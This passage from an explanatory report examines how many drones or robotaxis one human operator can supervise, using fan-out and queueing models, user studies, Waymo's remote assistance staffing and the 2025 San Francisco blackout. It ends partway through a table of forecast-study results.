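To measure these waits, the researchers asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones each. Most were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated drones in service. The drones flew planned routes to targets, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. This happened 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Each participant used one of four versions of the scheduling display. The most basic version was a table of times, and the most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

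Interaction waits averaged 82 seconds, queue waits 35 seconds and waits from lost awareness 264 seconds. Including these waits lowered the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which should have left people plenty of time.

One display was meant to help operators by highlighting upcoming busy periods and suggesting schedule changes. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and in the busier session they could not control even four effectively.

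The exact percentages are not reliable, because only three people used each display. The researchers also counted awareness as lost whenever a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing, so they could not distinguish someone who was thinking without touching the mouse from someone who had missed the problem. But the main result, that a drone may spend longer waiting for the operator to notice it than for the operator to become free, is plausible and important.

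### What counts as acceptable performance

The FleetScape experiment with six pilots shows how much the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the standard of performance. Before the main tests, Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average. This gave a fan-out of 263 / 24.8 = 10.6. They then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The last row of the table multiplies the average per drone by the number of drones.

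| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The estimate of 10.6 doesn't match a clear limit in the results. Pilots' awareness had already dropped with 10 drones, while the total inspected was still rising with 15. A company that only wanted more inspections would choose 15, but one that needed its pilots to notice a failing drone would stay closer to 5. Keeping pilots busy less than 70% of the time would allow 7 drones, within the range of 5 to 10 the researchers consider practical.

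Going from 5 to 10 drones added 184 inspected points, but going from 10 to 15 added only 100. Part of the reason may be that the site had just 532 points, so the largest fleet was running out of points to inspect. Olsen and Wood had the same problem in their maze and called it task saturation. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, in which each added vehicle contributes less until the total starts to fall.

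### Where the formula breaks down

The basic formula assumes that vehicles need help one after another at regular intervals. In practice, requests sometimes overlap, and at other times there are none. If the neglect and interaction times in the first example vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution), an operator with 11 drones is idle 16% of the time, but a drone that needs help waits an average of 64 seconds before receiving it. The help itself takes an average of 30 seconds.

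This also explains a result that seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports, from mathematics and simulation, that the maximum team size is always at least as large as fan-out. If the operator has idle moments, a twelfth drone can use some of them. Every drone then waits longer, but the fleet gets slightly more done, so the fleet that does the most work is larger than the fleet that gets help promptly.

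A common-cause failure causes longer delays than random variation in requests. If five drones lose their positioning signal together and each needs 45 seconds of attention, the last one waits three minutes before the operator starts on it. Sharing requests among several operators helps with ordinary clusters of requests, but much less when the whole fleet fails at once.

When vehicles need different amounts of help, the operator should add up the share of time each one takes instead of counting vehicles. A drone that needs 30 seconds of help after every 300 seconds of work takes up 30 / 330, or 9%, of the operator's time. One that is exploring a damaged building might need 120 seconds after every 300, which is 120 / 420, or 29%, about as much as three of the first kind.

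The formula also assumes that vehicles are independent. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes a classification by the researcher Michael Lewis, in which the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they are independent, but faster if the operator has to coordinate them. Four drones sharing a narrow street form 6 pairs that could get in each other's way, while ten form 45. If the operator has to keep all those pairs apart, a fan-out measured with four drones will be far too high for ten.

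### Whether swarm size matters

When an operator commands a swarm as one object, its size may hardly matter. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, use "scale invariance" for the goal of letting an operator manage a swarm of any size through an interface that hides the details of individual members. In the formula, the swarm then counts as one vehicle with its own neglect and interaction times.

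The strongest evidence comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), in which pilots from the delivery-drone company Wing supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two hour-long sessions. The target was 25 to 30 drones in the air in one session and 80 to 100 in the other. In each session, a crewed aircraft came near, then two did at once, and finally the weather turned bad. Sensors tracked the pilots' eye movements, heart rate, breathing and voice, and software turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

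The researchers found no significant difference in overall workload between the smaller and larger fleets. Workload generally stayed in the normal range, and the pilots' situation awareness was good to very good throughout. The report concludes that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

That conclusion is too broad. Only six pilots supervised the larger fleet, and a study of that size can easily miss a real difference. All of them did so in their second session, so practice may have offset some of the extra load. Most importantly, the researchers did not introduce events more often as the fleet grew. In a storm, for example, the pilot pauses operations once, whether there are 30 drones or 100. The drones handled their own routine problems, so the larger fleet didn't bring three times as many requests for help. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS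 Delivery Operations* (2025) concludes more cautiously that the number of drones had a small effect, while the mental and visual demands of the task explained more of the changes in workload.

Grosvenor and colleagues note that CCAST's operators repeatedly crossed the overload threshold, although their fleet was about as large as Wing's. They were choosing tactics and reacting to discoveries, while Wing's pilots mostly watched the airspace around drones that flew themselves. This suggests that an operator's workload depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of drones.

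Fleet size begins to matter again when individual faults take up too much of the operator's time. Suppose an operator directs five groups, each of which takes 3 minutes of attention an hour, however many drones are in it. Each drone also has a fault about once every 10 hours that takes the operator a minute to resolve. With 100 drones, the groups take 15 minutes an hour and the faults 10, for a total of 25. With 400 drones the total is 55 minutes, and with 500 it is 65, which is more than the operator has. Commanding by group keeps the time spent on groups constant, but only more reliable drones, or drones that deal with their own faults, can reduce the time spent on faults.

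Good design can therefore make workload nearly independent of swarm size, but only over a limited range and for work that seldom involves individual drones. Hiding individual drones also has a drawback because, as Hunt and colleagues point out, operators often still need to see them to diagnose faults. Experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) showed that large teams need group commands, but that these commands make it harder to observe and direct single members.

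### Why no single ratio fits every fleet

The same robot can have very different ratios in different jobs. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives measurements for one robot learning four tasks. The robot needed 21 seconds of human help in 2,472 seconds of operation on the task that was easiest to supervise, and 42 seconds in 1,365 on the hardest. Dividing operating time by help time gives upper limits of about 118 and 32 robots per person, respectively.

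According to Aerospace America, researchers at NASA's Langley centre showed operators mock-up screens for supervising aircraft and concluded that going from 4 aircraft to 10 would fundamentally change the task. A consultant who heard the presentation took this as the first practical sign of a limit, at about four aircraft, but Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator is asked to do. The operators were commenting on static screens, so the study did not measure how many aircraft they could supervise.

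Commercial UAV News reports that research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 identified communication requirements, rather than the number of drones, as the main influence on operators' workload. If each drone requires 20 seconds of radio calls every 10 minutes, 30 drones fill the operator's time even if none has a fault. Samantha Emerson, who leads related research for NASA at the company Aptima, told Urban Air Mobility News that the ratio also depends on other air traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role.

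### Estimating the number for a particular task

The city therefore has to work out its own number. It should first define acceptable performance, for example that a drone in trouble waits no more than 45 seconds on average. Then it should measure neglect and interaction times while real operators do the job, since tests of drones alone give figures that are too high. The measurements should cover difficult cases as well as typical ones, and include the time operators take to notice a problem and switch to it.

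The next step is a simulation, because waiting times depend on the size of the fleet. Cummings and Mitchell measured queues with four drones, and their figures would be too low for ten. The table shows the results for one operator if each drone works for an average of 300 seconds and then needs an average of 45 seconds of attention, including switching. Both times vary at random, as before.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait before help |
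|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 22 seconds |
| 5 | 60% | 33 seconds |
| 6 | 69% | 46 seconds |
| 7 | 77% | 63 seconds |

The formula allowed 7 drones, but a 45-second limit on the average wait allows only 5. A fuller simulation can also include the operators' fatigue and workload. *Physical Robot Swarm Testbed at ARL* (Humann, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a US Army simulation that models these along with the drones to help choose a team size. The city should also simulate several drones failing together, because the average wait is a poor guide to the wait in the worst minute of the day.

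Finally, the city has to test the estimate with people. ASSURE's *A26 Final Report* (2021), from a university research alliance on drone safety, also starts with computer models to find out which factors matter and then tests with people. The best tests try fleets below, at and above the estimate, as Xu and colleagues did, and record missed faults as well as completed work. Olsen and Wood suggest the quicker method of giving people more robots than they can handle and counting how many they keep working. This is suitable for comparing two displays in a simulator, but the surplus robots are distracting, and the count doesn't show whether the operator would notice a fault.

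Some of the tests should use real drones. Humann and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed more physical signs of stress with real robots than with simulated ones, and more with larger swarms than with smaller ones. An operator who copes with five simulated drones may cope with fewer real ones flying over a crowded street. If operators miss faults when supervising five drones, the city should assign them four, even if the formula or the regulations allow more.

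## Staffing a remote support centre and preparing for surges

Requests from a robotaxi company's whole fleet go to one pool of operators at its remote support centre, and the company has to decide how large that pool should be. Waymo, the leading company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 operators (which it calls remote assistance agents) on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week.

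### Vehicles per operator

With 70 operators, there are about 23 vehicles in service per operator at an average moment, assuming those vehicles average 15 miles an hour, including stops. At that speed, driving four million miles a week takes about 267,000 vehicle-hours. Dividing by the 168 hours in a week gives about 1,590 vehicles in service at once. If the average speed were 10 miles an hour, there would be 34 per operator, and at 20 there would be 17. Dividing the full fleet of 3,000 by 70 gives 43 per operator, which is too high because many vehicles are parked or charging at any moment and need no help on the road.

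Even 23 vehicles per operator is not a fan-out, because no Waymo operator is assigned 23 vehicles. According to Waymo, its operators don't monitor vehicles continuously but answer questions that the vehicles send, and a vehicle can reject the advice. Their workload therefore depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each answer takes. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 operators working without pause could give 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate is presumably much lower, but outsiders can't tell whether vehicles request help every 5 miles or every 500. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote operators in February 2026. None disclosed how often the operators step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

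The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the 70 operators work in four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. Because this team also handles crashes and safety incidents, it is probably the busiest in an emergency.

Remote driving needs far more staff than remote assistance. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated remote driving of Dutch freight trucks. Each operator drives one truck for a trip, then can drive another while the first loads or unloads. The simulated company needed at most 0.6 operators per truck to avoid delays, or 0.4 if it accepted small delays. Waymo has an estimated 0.04 remote assistance agents per moving vehicle.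 Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, but they have since loosened the rule.

### How a queue grows

A support centre that copes easily on most days can fail within minutes. Suppose, for example, that 10 operators support 800 vehicles and take an average of 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each vehicle makes one request an hour, and those 800 requests keep the operators busy 67% of the time.

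Because requests come at random, some still have to wait. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use for staffing, gives the probability of waiting. Let N be the number of operators and A the average number that the requests keep busy, here 800 / 120 = 6.67. The formula is:

P(wait) = T / (S + T)

T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = the sum of A^k / k! for every k from 0 to N − 1

In the example, T is 143 and S is 678, so the probability of waiting is 143 / 821, or about 17.5%. The average wait over all requests is that probability divided by the operators' spare capacity, which is 1,200 − 800 = 400 requests an hour. This gives 0.175 / 400 hours, or about 1.6 seconds.

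The wait lengthens slowly at first as vehicles ask more often, then very fast:

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Operators busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.2 | 80% | 6 seconds |
| 1.4 | 93% | 35 seconds |

At 1.5 requests per vehicle per hour, the operators have no spare time left.

Now suppose the traffic lights fail and each vehicle asks for help after every 6 minutes of driving. The Erlang C formula no longer applies, because vehicles would make more requests than the operators could ever answer. The wait is still easy to work out:

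1. The operators answer 1,200 requests an hour, as fast as they can.
2. With 800 vehicles taking turns, each one gets an answer every 800 / 1,200 of an hour, or 40 minutes.
3. In those 40 minutes, the vehicle drives for 6 minutes and receives help for half a minute.
4. It spends the other 33.5 minutes waiting.

At any moment about 670 vehicles are waiting, 10 are receiving help and 120 are driving. The queue stops growing at that point only because waiting vehicles don't send new requests. If the 6 minutes is an average and individual times vary at random, more than half the fleet is stopped 6 minutes after the lights fail, and almost three-quarters after 12.

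### Requests that arrive in batches

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive one at a time and independently. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) works out how to staff a centre where requests arrive in batches. In the service it considers, a vehicle approaching a confusing situation sends a description of it to the centre, and software simulates many ways the situation could develop. Operators each take one version and decide what the vehicle should do, so the vehicle has an answer ready for whichever version occurs. A single vehicle can therefore occupy hundreds of operators at once.

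The model treats unfinished work like water in a reservoir, with a level that jumps when a batch arrives and falls as operators finish tasks. The centre needs enough operators to keep the level below capacity nearly all the time. In the calculations, the operators may all be busy only 0.1% of the time. A stricter version of the target also requires enough free operators to start on the whole next batch immediately.

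Daw and colleagues also give an approximation that is easier to calculate. The centre takes the average number of busy operators and adds a margin for variation, which is 3.09 standard deviations for a 0.1% target. If batches of n requests arrive at random λ times a minute and each request takes 1/μ minutes on average, then:

average busy = nλ / μ

variance = n(n + 1)λ / 2μ

With requests that take one minute each, the approximation gives these results:

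| Requests arriving each minute | Average operators busy | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single requests | 100 | 131 |
| 10 batches of 10 | 100 | 173 |
| 20 batches of 10 | 200 | 303 |
| 10 batches of 20 | 200 | 342 |

The first two rows describe the same amount of work, but requests that arrive in batches require 42 more operators, so a manager who counted only requests per minute would hire too few people. The last two rows show that larger batches require more operators than more frequent ones. In the full model, doubling the batch size exactly doubles the number of operators needed, while doubling the frequency less than doubles it. For example, drivers in Los Angeles cover 2.1 times as many miles as those in Minneapolis, but Daw and colleagues calculated that a centre for all of Los Angeles's traffic would need only 1.8 times as many operators. They warn that the approximation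 can fail when batches are rare.

These comparisons are more reliable than the study's absolute staff numbers. The researchers estimated how often vehicles need help from companies' reports to California on how often automated driving disengages during tests. Waymo's rate in 2018 was one disengagement per 11,154 miles. At that rate, its entire fleet in February 2026 would have made about two requests for help an hour, and Waymo would not have needed 70 people to answer them. Vehicles evidently also send many requests, such as requests for confirmation, that the reports don't count.

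In a blackout, the batch of requests comes from many vehicles with the same problem rather than from one vehicle with many possible futures. Daw and colleagues suggest that requests arriving in quick succession may behave much like a batch. If so, the result for batch size means that a growing company loses its usual staffing advantage in a blackout. A larger fleet normally needs fewer operators per vehicle, but in a blackout a fleet twice as large sends about twice as many requests at once.

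*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) considers the extreme case in which every vehicle in a city stops because a government has deliberately halted traffic, for instance by jamming radio signals or closing roads on digital maps. Goodall had used the Erlang C formula to estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if it were automated, assuming that a vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. About 12 million vehicles are on US roads at any moment, 147,000 of them in Boston. If all the vehicles on Boston's roads needed a remote driver simultaneously, the whole national workforce could take 13% of them, and fewer in practice because many operators would be off shift.

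The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagements, so the national estimate is probably much too low for ordinary days. Goodall's comparison is harsher than a blackout in one respect, because remote driving occupies an operator for much longer than answering a question does.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer.

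Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and for several hours the vehicles crossed without notable problems. At about 5 pm, the vehicles began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Operators took longer to answer, and some vehicles stood at dark junctions in already disorderly traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking vehicles or calling them back to their depots. It had been recalling some since about 3 pm because its own facilities had also lost power.

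The Commission requires companies to count every stop of two minutes or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 such stops in the affected area. Over 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. Its summary also mistakenly refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, when at most 829 vehicles made those stops, an average of about two each.

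Waymo objects to counting all 1,593 stops as failures caused by the blackout. It says some vehicles may have stopped for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge or another stationary car, and others because of erratic drivers. It adds that nobody can be sure a vehicle needed help without an expert review of each stop.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 separate reports of problems with driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, against 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. A stopped Waymo also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo's emergency hotline about that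 car at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, the mayor texted Waymo about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue.

Waymo's objection is valid but limited. The city records one stop that the evening backlog can't explain, because firefighters had to move a Waymo at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge. But the filing doesn't give the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday, which would show roughly how many the blackout added. It also omits how long the stops lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove off would count among the 96%. SFMTA has asked for the duration and location of each stop, which Waymo treats as confidential in its regular reports. The city's count is also imperfect, because staff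 dealing with an emergency had little time to write reports, and the agency acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the vehicles from those of the blackout.

The published figures don't fully explain the backlog either. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings had fallen within a single hour and every one had required a 30-second answer, the answers would have taken 29 hours of work, less than half of what 70 operators can do in an hour. Perhaps the answers took much longer, fewer operators were available, or the gridlock produced many other requests. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written just after the blackout, that if a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can also grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

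### Remedies

Waymo and the city have proposed several ways to prevent a repeat. The invented centre with 800 vehicles gives a rough idea of what more staff or fewer requests can achieve once the lights have failed:

| Change | Average wait | Vehicles driving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 minutes | 120 |
| Twice as many operators | 13.5 minutes | 240 |
| Half as many requests | 27.5 minutes | 240 |
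| Both | 7.5 minutes | 480 |
| 90% fewer requests | About 2 seconds | Nearly all 800 |

Demand is so far above capacity that small improvements still leave most of the fleet stopped. If the number of requests stayed the same, the centre would need more than 60 operators to answer promptly. Eliminating nearly all requests works much better than adding operators, and Waymo has mostly taken this approach.

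#### Marking the blackout and asking less often

Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its vehicles more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that vehicles in a region-wide outage no longer need to contact an operator at these lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent another surge like the one in December, provided that somebody marks the region promptly and the vehicles receive the message.

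It also removes a check, because vehicles used to need an operator's consent to cross a dark junction in doubtful cases and now decide alone. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and is adapting them to its present scale. Whether this is safe depends on how often operators used to tell a vehicle not to go, which Waymo hasn't published. If they almost never did, the confirmations mainly caused delay, but if they did so once in 1,000 requests, dropping 7,000 requests would send about seven vehicles into a junction at the wrong moment.

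Police officers directing traffic are a particular concern. They took over some San Francisco junctions during the blackout, and a vehicle that treats every dark light as a four-way stop may ignore an officer's signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. Hogan does not link the recall to the reduction in confirmations, but the recall shows that the vehicles had trouble with manually controlled junctions, which are common in blackouts. Waymo would do well to keep asking operators when a person is directing traffic.

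#### Surge alerts and early suspension

Waymo has also introduced internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. An alert saves time only if someone is ready to act on it. In the invented example, half the fleet is stationary within about 5 minutes, while in San Francisco 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension. An alert based on the number of dark traffic lights that vehicles encounter could come even earlier, because the first lights failed hours before the requests piled up.

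The company can reduce the operators' load by taking vehicles off the road. If each vehicle requests help after 6 minutes of driving, the 10 operators can keep up with about 130 vehicles, so the company would have to withdraw more than 80% of its fleet. Withdrawing vehicles is slow once the queue has formed. With 670 vehicles waiting, the operators need 33.5 minutes to answer each one once. If every vehicle then needs two more answers on its way to a parking space, clearing the streets takes about 100 minutes. This may partly explain why San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

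Suspending service early leaves passengers without transport, perhaps unnecessarily, since the power may return in ten minutes. Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that the company didn't immediately cancel trips because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return proved too optimistic. A company could limit the disruption by suspending service in stages. It could first stop accepting new trips in the affected area, then let current trips finish, and recall the remaining vehicles only if requests to the support centre keep rising. It also needs parking spaces outside its depots, which may have lost power too.

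#### Reserve staff

Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the hearing, said that Waymo should be able to switch to a much larger workforce in emergencies. Waymo's filing describes incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, but they coordinate the response rather than answer requests from hundreds of vehicles. Reserve operators who could answer those requests would have to be trained in advance, and awake and connected within minutes. The example suggests that even twice the usual number of operators would leave most of the fleet waiting.

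Reserves would help far more on the emergency hotline. City dispatchers made 31 calls to it between roughly 3 and 8 pm, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of that time on hold, and one member of staff stayed on the line for 53 minutes. If each call had required five minutes of conversation, all 31 would have taken about half of one person's time over those five hours. Other callers may have used the line too, but a few people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly every call immediately. Mahmood compared the delay with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, according to SFMTA.

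Somebody also has to go out and move the vehicles that can't drive away. At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relies too much on emergency crews for this. One idea was to pay workers from companies such as the food delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars. These workers might manage simple tasks, but they would have to drive through the same gridlock to reach the cars.

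San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at the hearing to say how many operators it has per vehicle or when it would increase its capacity, which strengthens the case for these requirements. Without this information, the city can't judge whether the company could handle a larger blackout, or the same blackout with twice as many vehicles.

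### Later stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

By August 2026, Waymo was deploying vehicles to 15 US cities, where they still met situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In one such situation, on the 4 July holiday in San Francisco, Waymo cars stood in gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote operators can't move a car with an empty battery, so neither fewer confirmations nor more remote staff would have freed these cars. The company needed to withdraw vehicles while they still had enough charge, or to have more recovery crews nearby.

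The largest known stoppage in China also had a different cause, which police gave in a preliminary finding as a system failure. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu says that at least 100 vehicles were reportedly affected. Police reported no injuries.

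One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the screen phone brought a rescue, according to 凤凰网. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger's better experience. The screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then pressed the emergency button and within about ten seconds reached a person, who blamed a network fault and said it was fine to get out.

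凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to a loss of communication between the vehicles and the company's cloud computers, which triggered the minimal risk condition, in this case stopping on the spot. If that is right, extra operators, marking a region or sending the fleet new instructions would not have helped, because nobody could have communicated with the vehicles. Stopping is dangerous when 100 cars do it on fast roads, though it may be sensible for one car that loses its connection on a quiet street.

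China's draft national safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires a vehicle to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. For instance, a car might continue slowly to the next safe place to pull over. Companies would have to show that their vehicles can get out of the way without help, an ability that matters more in a network failure than the size of the support centre.

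San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that Chinese authorities began authorising robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months. In August, Apollo Go resumed service in some outlying districts of Wuhan. In early September, FintecDaily reported that the company still hadn't publicly explained the cause or what it had changed, so other companies can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

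## Predicting what the fleet will do

An operator who only answers requests learns about a problem after a vehicle has encountered it. Ten seconds' warning can be enough to take over a car before it hits another, and ten minutes' can be enough to launch more drones before a deadline. How much warning an operator can get depends on whether they want to predict where each vehicle will go, how the group will behave, or when the fleet will need human help.

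### Vehicles, groups and requests for help

Predicting every vehicle's position correctly gets harder as the fleet grows. Suppose software predicts where each of 100 drones will be in a minute, and each prediction has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average, one drone will be somewhere the operator doesn't expect, and the forecast doesn't show which one. For a 99% chance of getting the whole fleet right, each prediction would need a 99.99% chance of being right.

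Predicting the group can be easier than predicting each drone because individual errors partly cancel out. If each drone ends up about 10 metres from its predicted position, in a random direction, the average position of 100 drones is off by about 1 metre. The errors don't cancel if they have a common cause, such as a wind that pushes every drone 10 metres east. An average can also mislead when a swarm might do one of two things. If the swarm passes left of a tower in half of the simulated runs and right of it in the other half, the average path goes through the tower.

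Some requests for help are easy to predict. If 100 drones with 25-minute batteries take off within ten minutes of each other, they will all need to land within ten minutes of each other, and the operator can prepare for that. Most trouble is rarer and less regular, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose that each minute, one drone in a fleet of 100 is about to need help. Software that flags 90% of those drones, and wrongly flags 5% of the others, produces an average of 0.9 correct alerts and about 5 false ones a minute, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. Wang and colleagues, who built the HECTOR planning system, say that no universal metric reliably predicts whether a plan will remain sound once the robots start carrying it out, and conclude that people still need to check the plans.

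### What each method guarantees

The simplest way to predict what a vehicle will do is to have it share its plan. In HECTOR, each robot's plan is a list of timed actions, each with a start time, a destination and a task. Software can compare these lists and find, for example, that two drones will be at the same corner at the same moment. But a drone may not follow its plan. It may swerve around a crane, or have a faulty position sensor and report a path that it isn't flying, so software also has to watch for departures from the plan. People and vehicles outside the fleet don't share plans.

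A reachable set covers everywhere the vehicle could physically go in a given time, whatever its plan. If the assumed limits are correct, the vehicle cannot be outside the set, which is a much stronger guarantee than a prediction based on the plan can give. The limits must account for conditions such as wind. A drone that flies at up to 15 metres a second through still air can cover 150 metres in 10 seconds, but 250 metres with a 10-metre-a-second tailwind.

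Reachable sets also grow quickly. In still air, the drone could be anywhere within 900 metres after a minute, an area 36 times as large as after 10 seconds. By then the sets of 100 drones over a city would overlap almost everywhere, and the operator could not use them to tell which drones are likely to meet. Reachable sets are most useful over a few seconds.

For longer forecasts, software can use a digital twin, a simulation that continually takes in the state of the real vehicles. The software copies the current state and simulates what happens next many times, faster than real time, with different winds and breakdowns. If a drone runs out of battery in 30 of 1,000 runs, the estimated risk is 3%. If it never happens in 1,000 runs, the risk is probably below 0.3%, but not necessarily zero. Both figures describe the simulation, so they don't account for hazards missing from it, such as a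 crane in the real street.

The CCAST team used its simulator mainly before missions, to test its plans and, according to Adams and colleagues, to check for congestion. A digital twin would also update its forecasts during the mission.

Software can also learn to forecast from past flights. A learned forecast has no guarantee by itself, but a method called conformal prediction can add an error bound. For example, the city compares 99 past forecasts with the drones' actual positions and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 12 metres, a circle with a 12-metre radius around the next forecast position has at least a 95% chance of containing the drone. This guarantee holds only if the new flight resembles the old ones, which is doubtful just after an earthquake.

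With 100 drones, about five will be outside their circles at any moment. If the operator needs a bound that holds for the whole fleet, the city should record the largest error among all the drones on each of the 99 occasions, then sort those 99 errors. The circles will be wider, but all 100 drones will be inside them at least 95% of the time.

Model checking starts with a precise statement about a mathematical model of the swarm, such as "no drone ever loses contact with all the others". Software then checks every state the model can reach, and either proves the statement or finds a case where it fails. The proof holds for the real drones only to the extent that the model matches them.

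The number of states is the main obstacle. A model that records only which of 8 areas a drone is in and which of 5 levels its battery is at has 40 states for one drone. For ten drones it has 40^10, or about 10 million billion. Instead of checking every state, researchers often run the model many times with random choices, which they call statistical model checking. This is much faster, but it gives an estimate, as a simulation does, rather than a proof.

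### A live forecast for drone deliveries

*A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether statistical model checking helps an operator during a mission. The 180 participants were recruited online, and few had ever worked with drones. Each had six minutes and a budget of £2,000 to complete 40 simulated deliveries. The drones chose their own deliveries, and the operator only decided how many drones to use, from 3 to 10. Using more drones completed the deliveries sooner but cost more.

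The model had the 8 areas and 5 battery levels described above. For each forecast, it started from the drones' current positions and battery levels and calculated the probability of finishing by various times. The screen displayed the time at which that probability reached 99%. The software also repeated the calculation with one more drone and one fewer, so the operator could see the effect of adding or removing a drone before doing it.

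The researchers first compared the model's forecast with no forecast. They then built a fake forecast, which picked a random time between 200 and 400 seconds in the future, however the mission was going, and ran two more experiments with it. Each of the three experiments had 60 people, and everyone tried both of the conditions in their experiment:

| Experiment | Forecast | Finished in time | Average number of drones | Cost per delivery |
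|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29 of 60 | 5.8 | £52.85 |
| 1 | Model | 46 of 60 | 6.1 | £52.83 |
| 2 | None | 25 of 60 | 5.6 | £51.46 |
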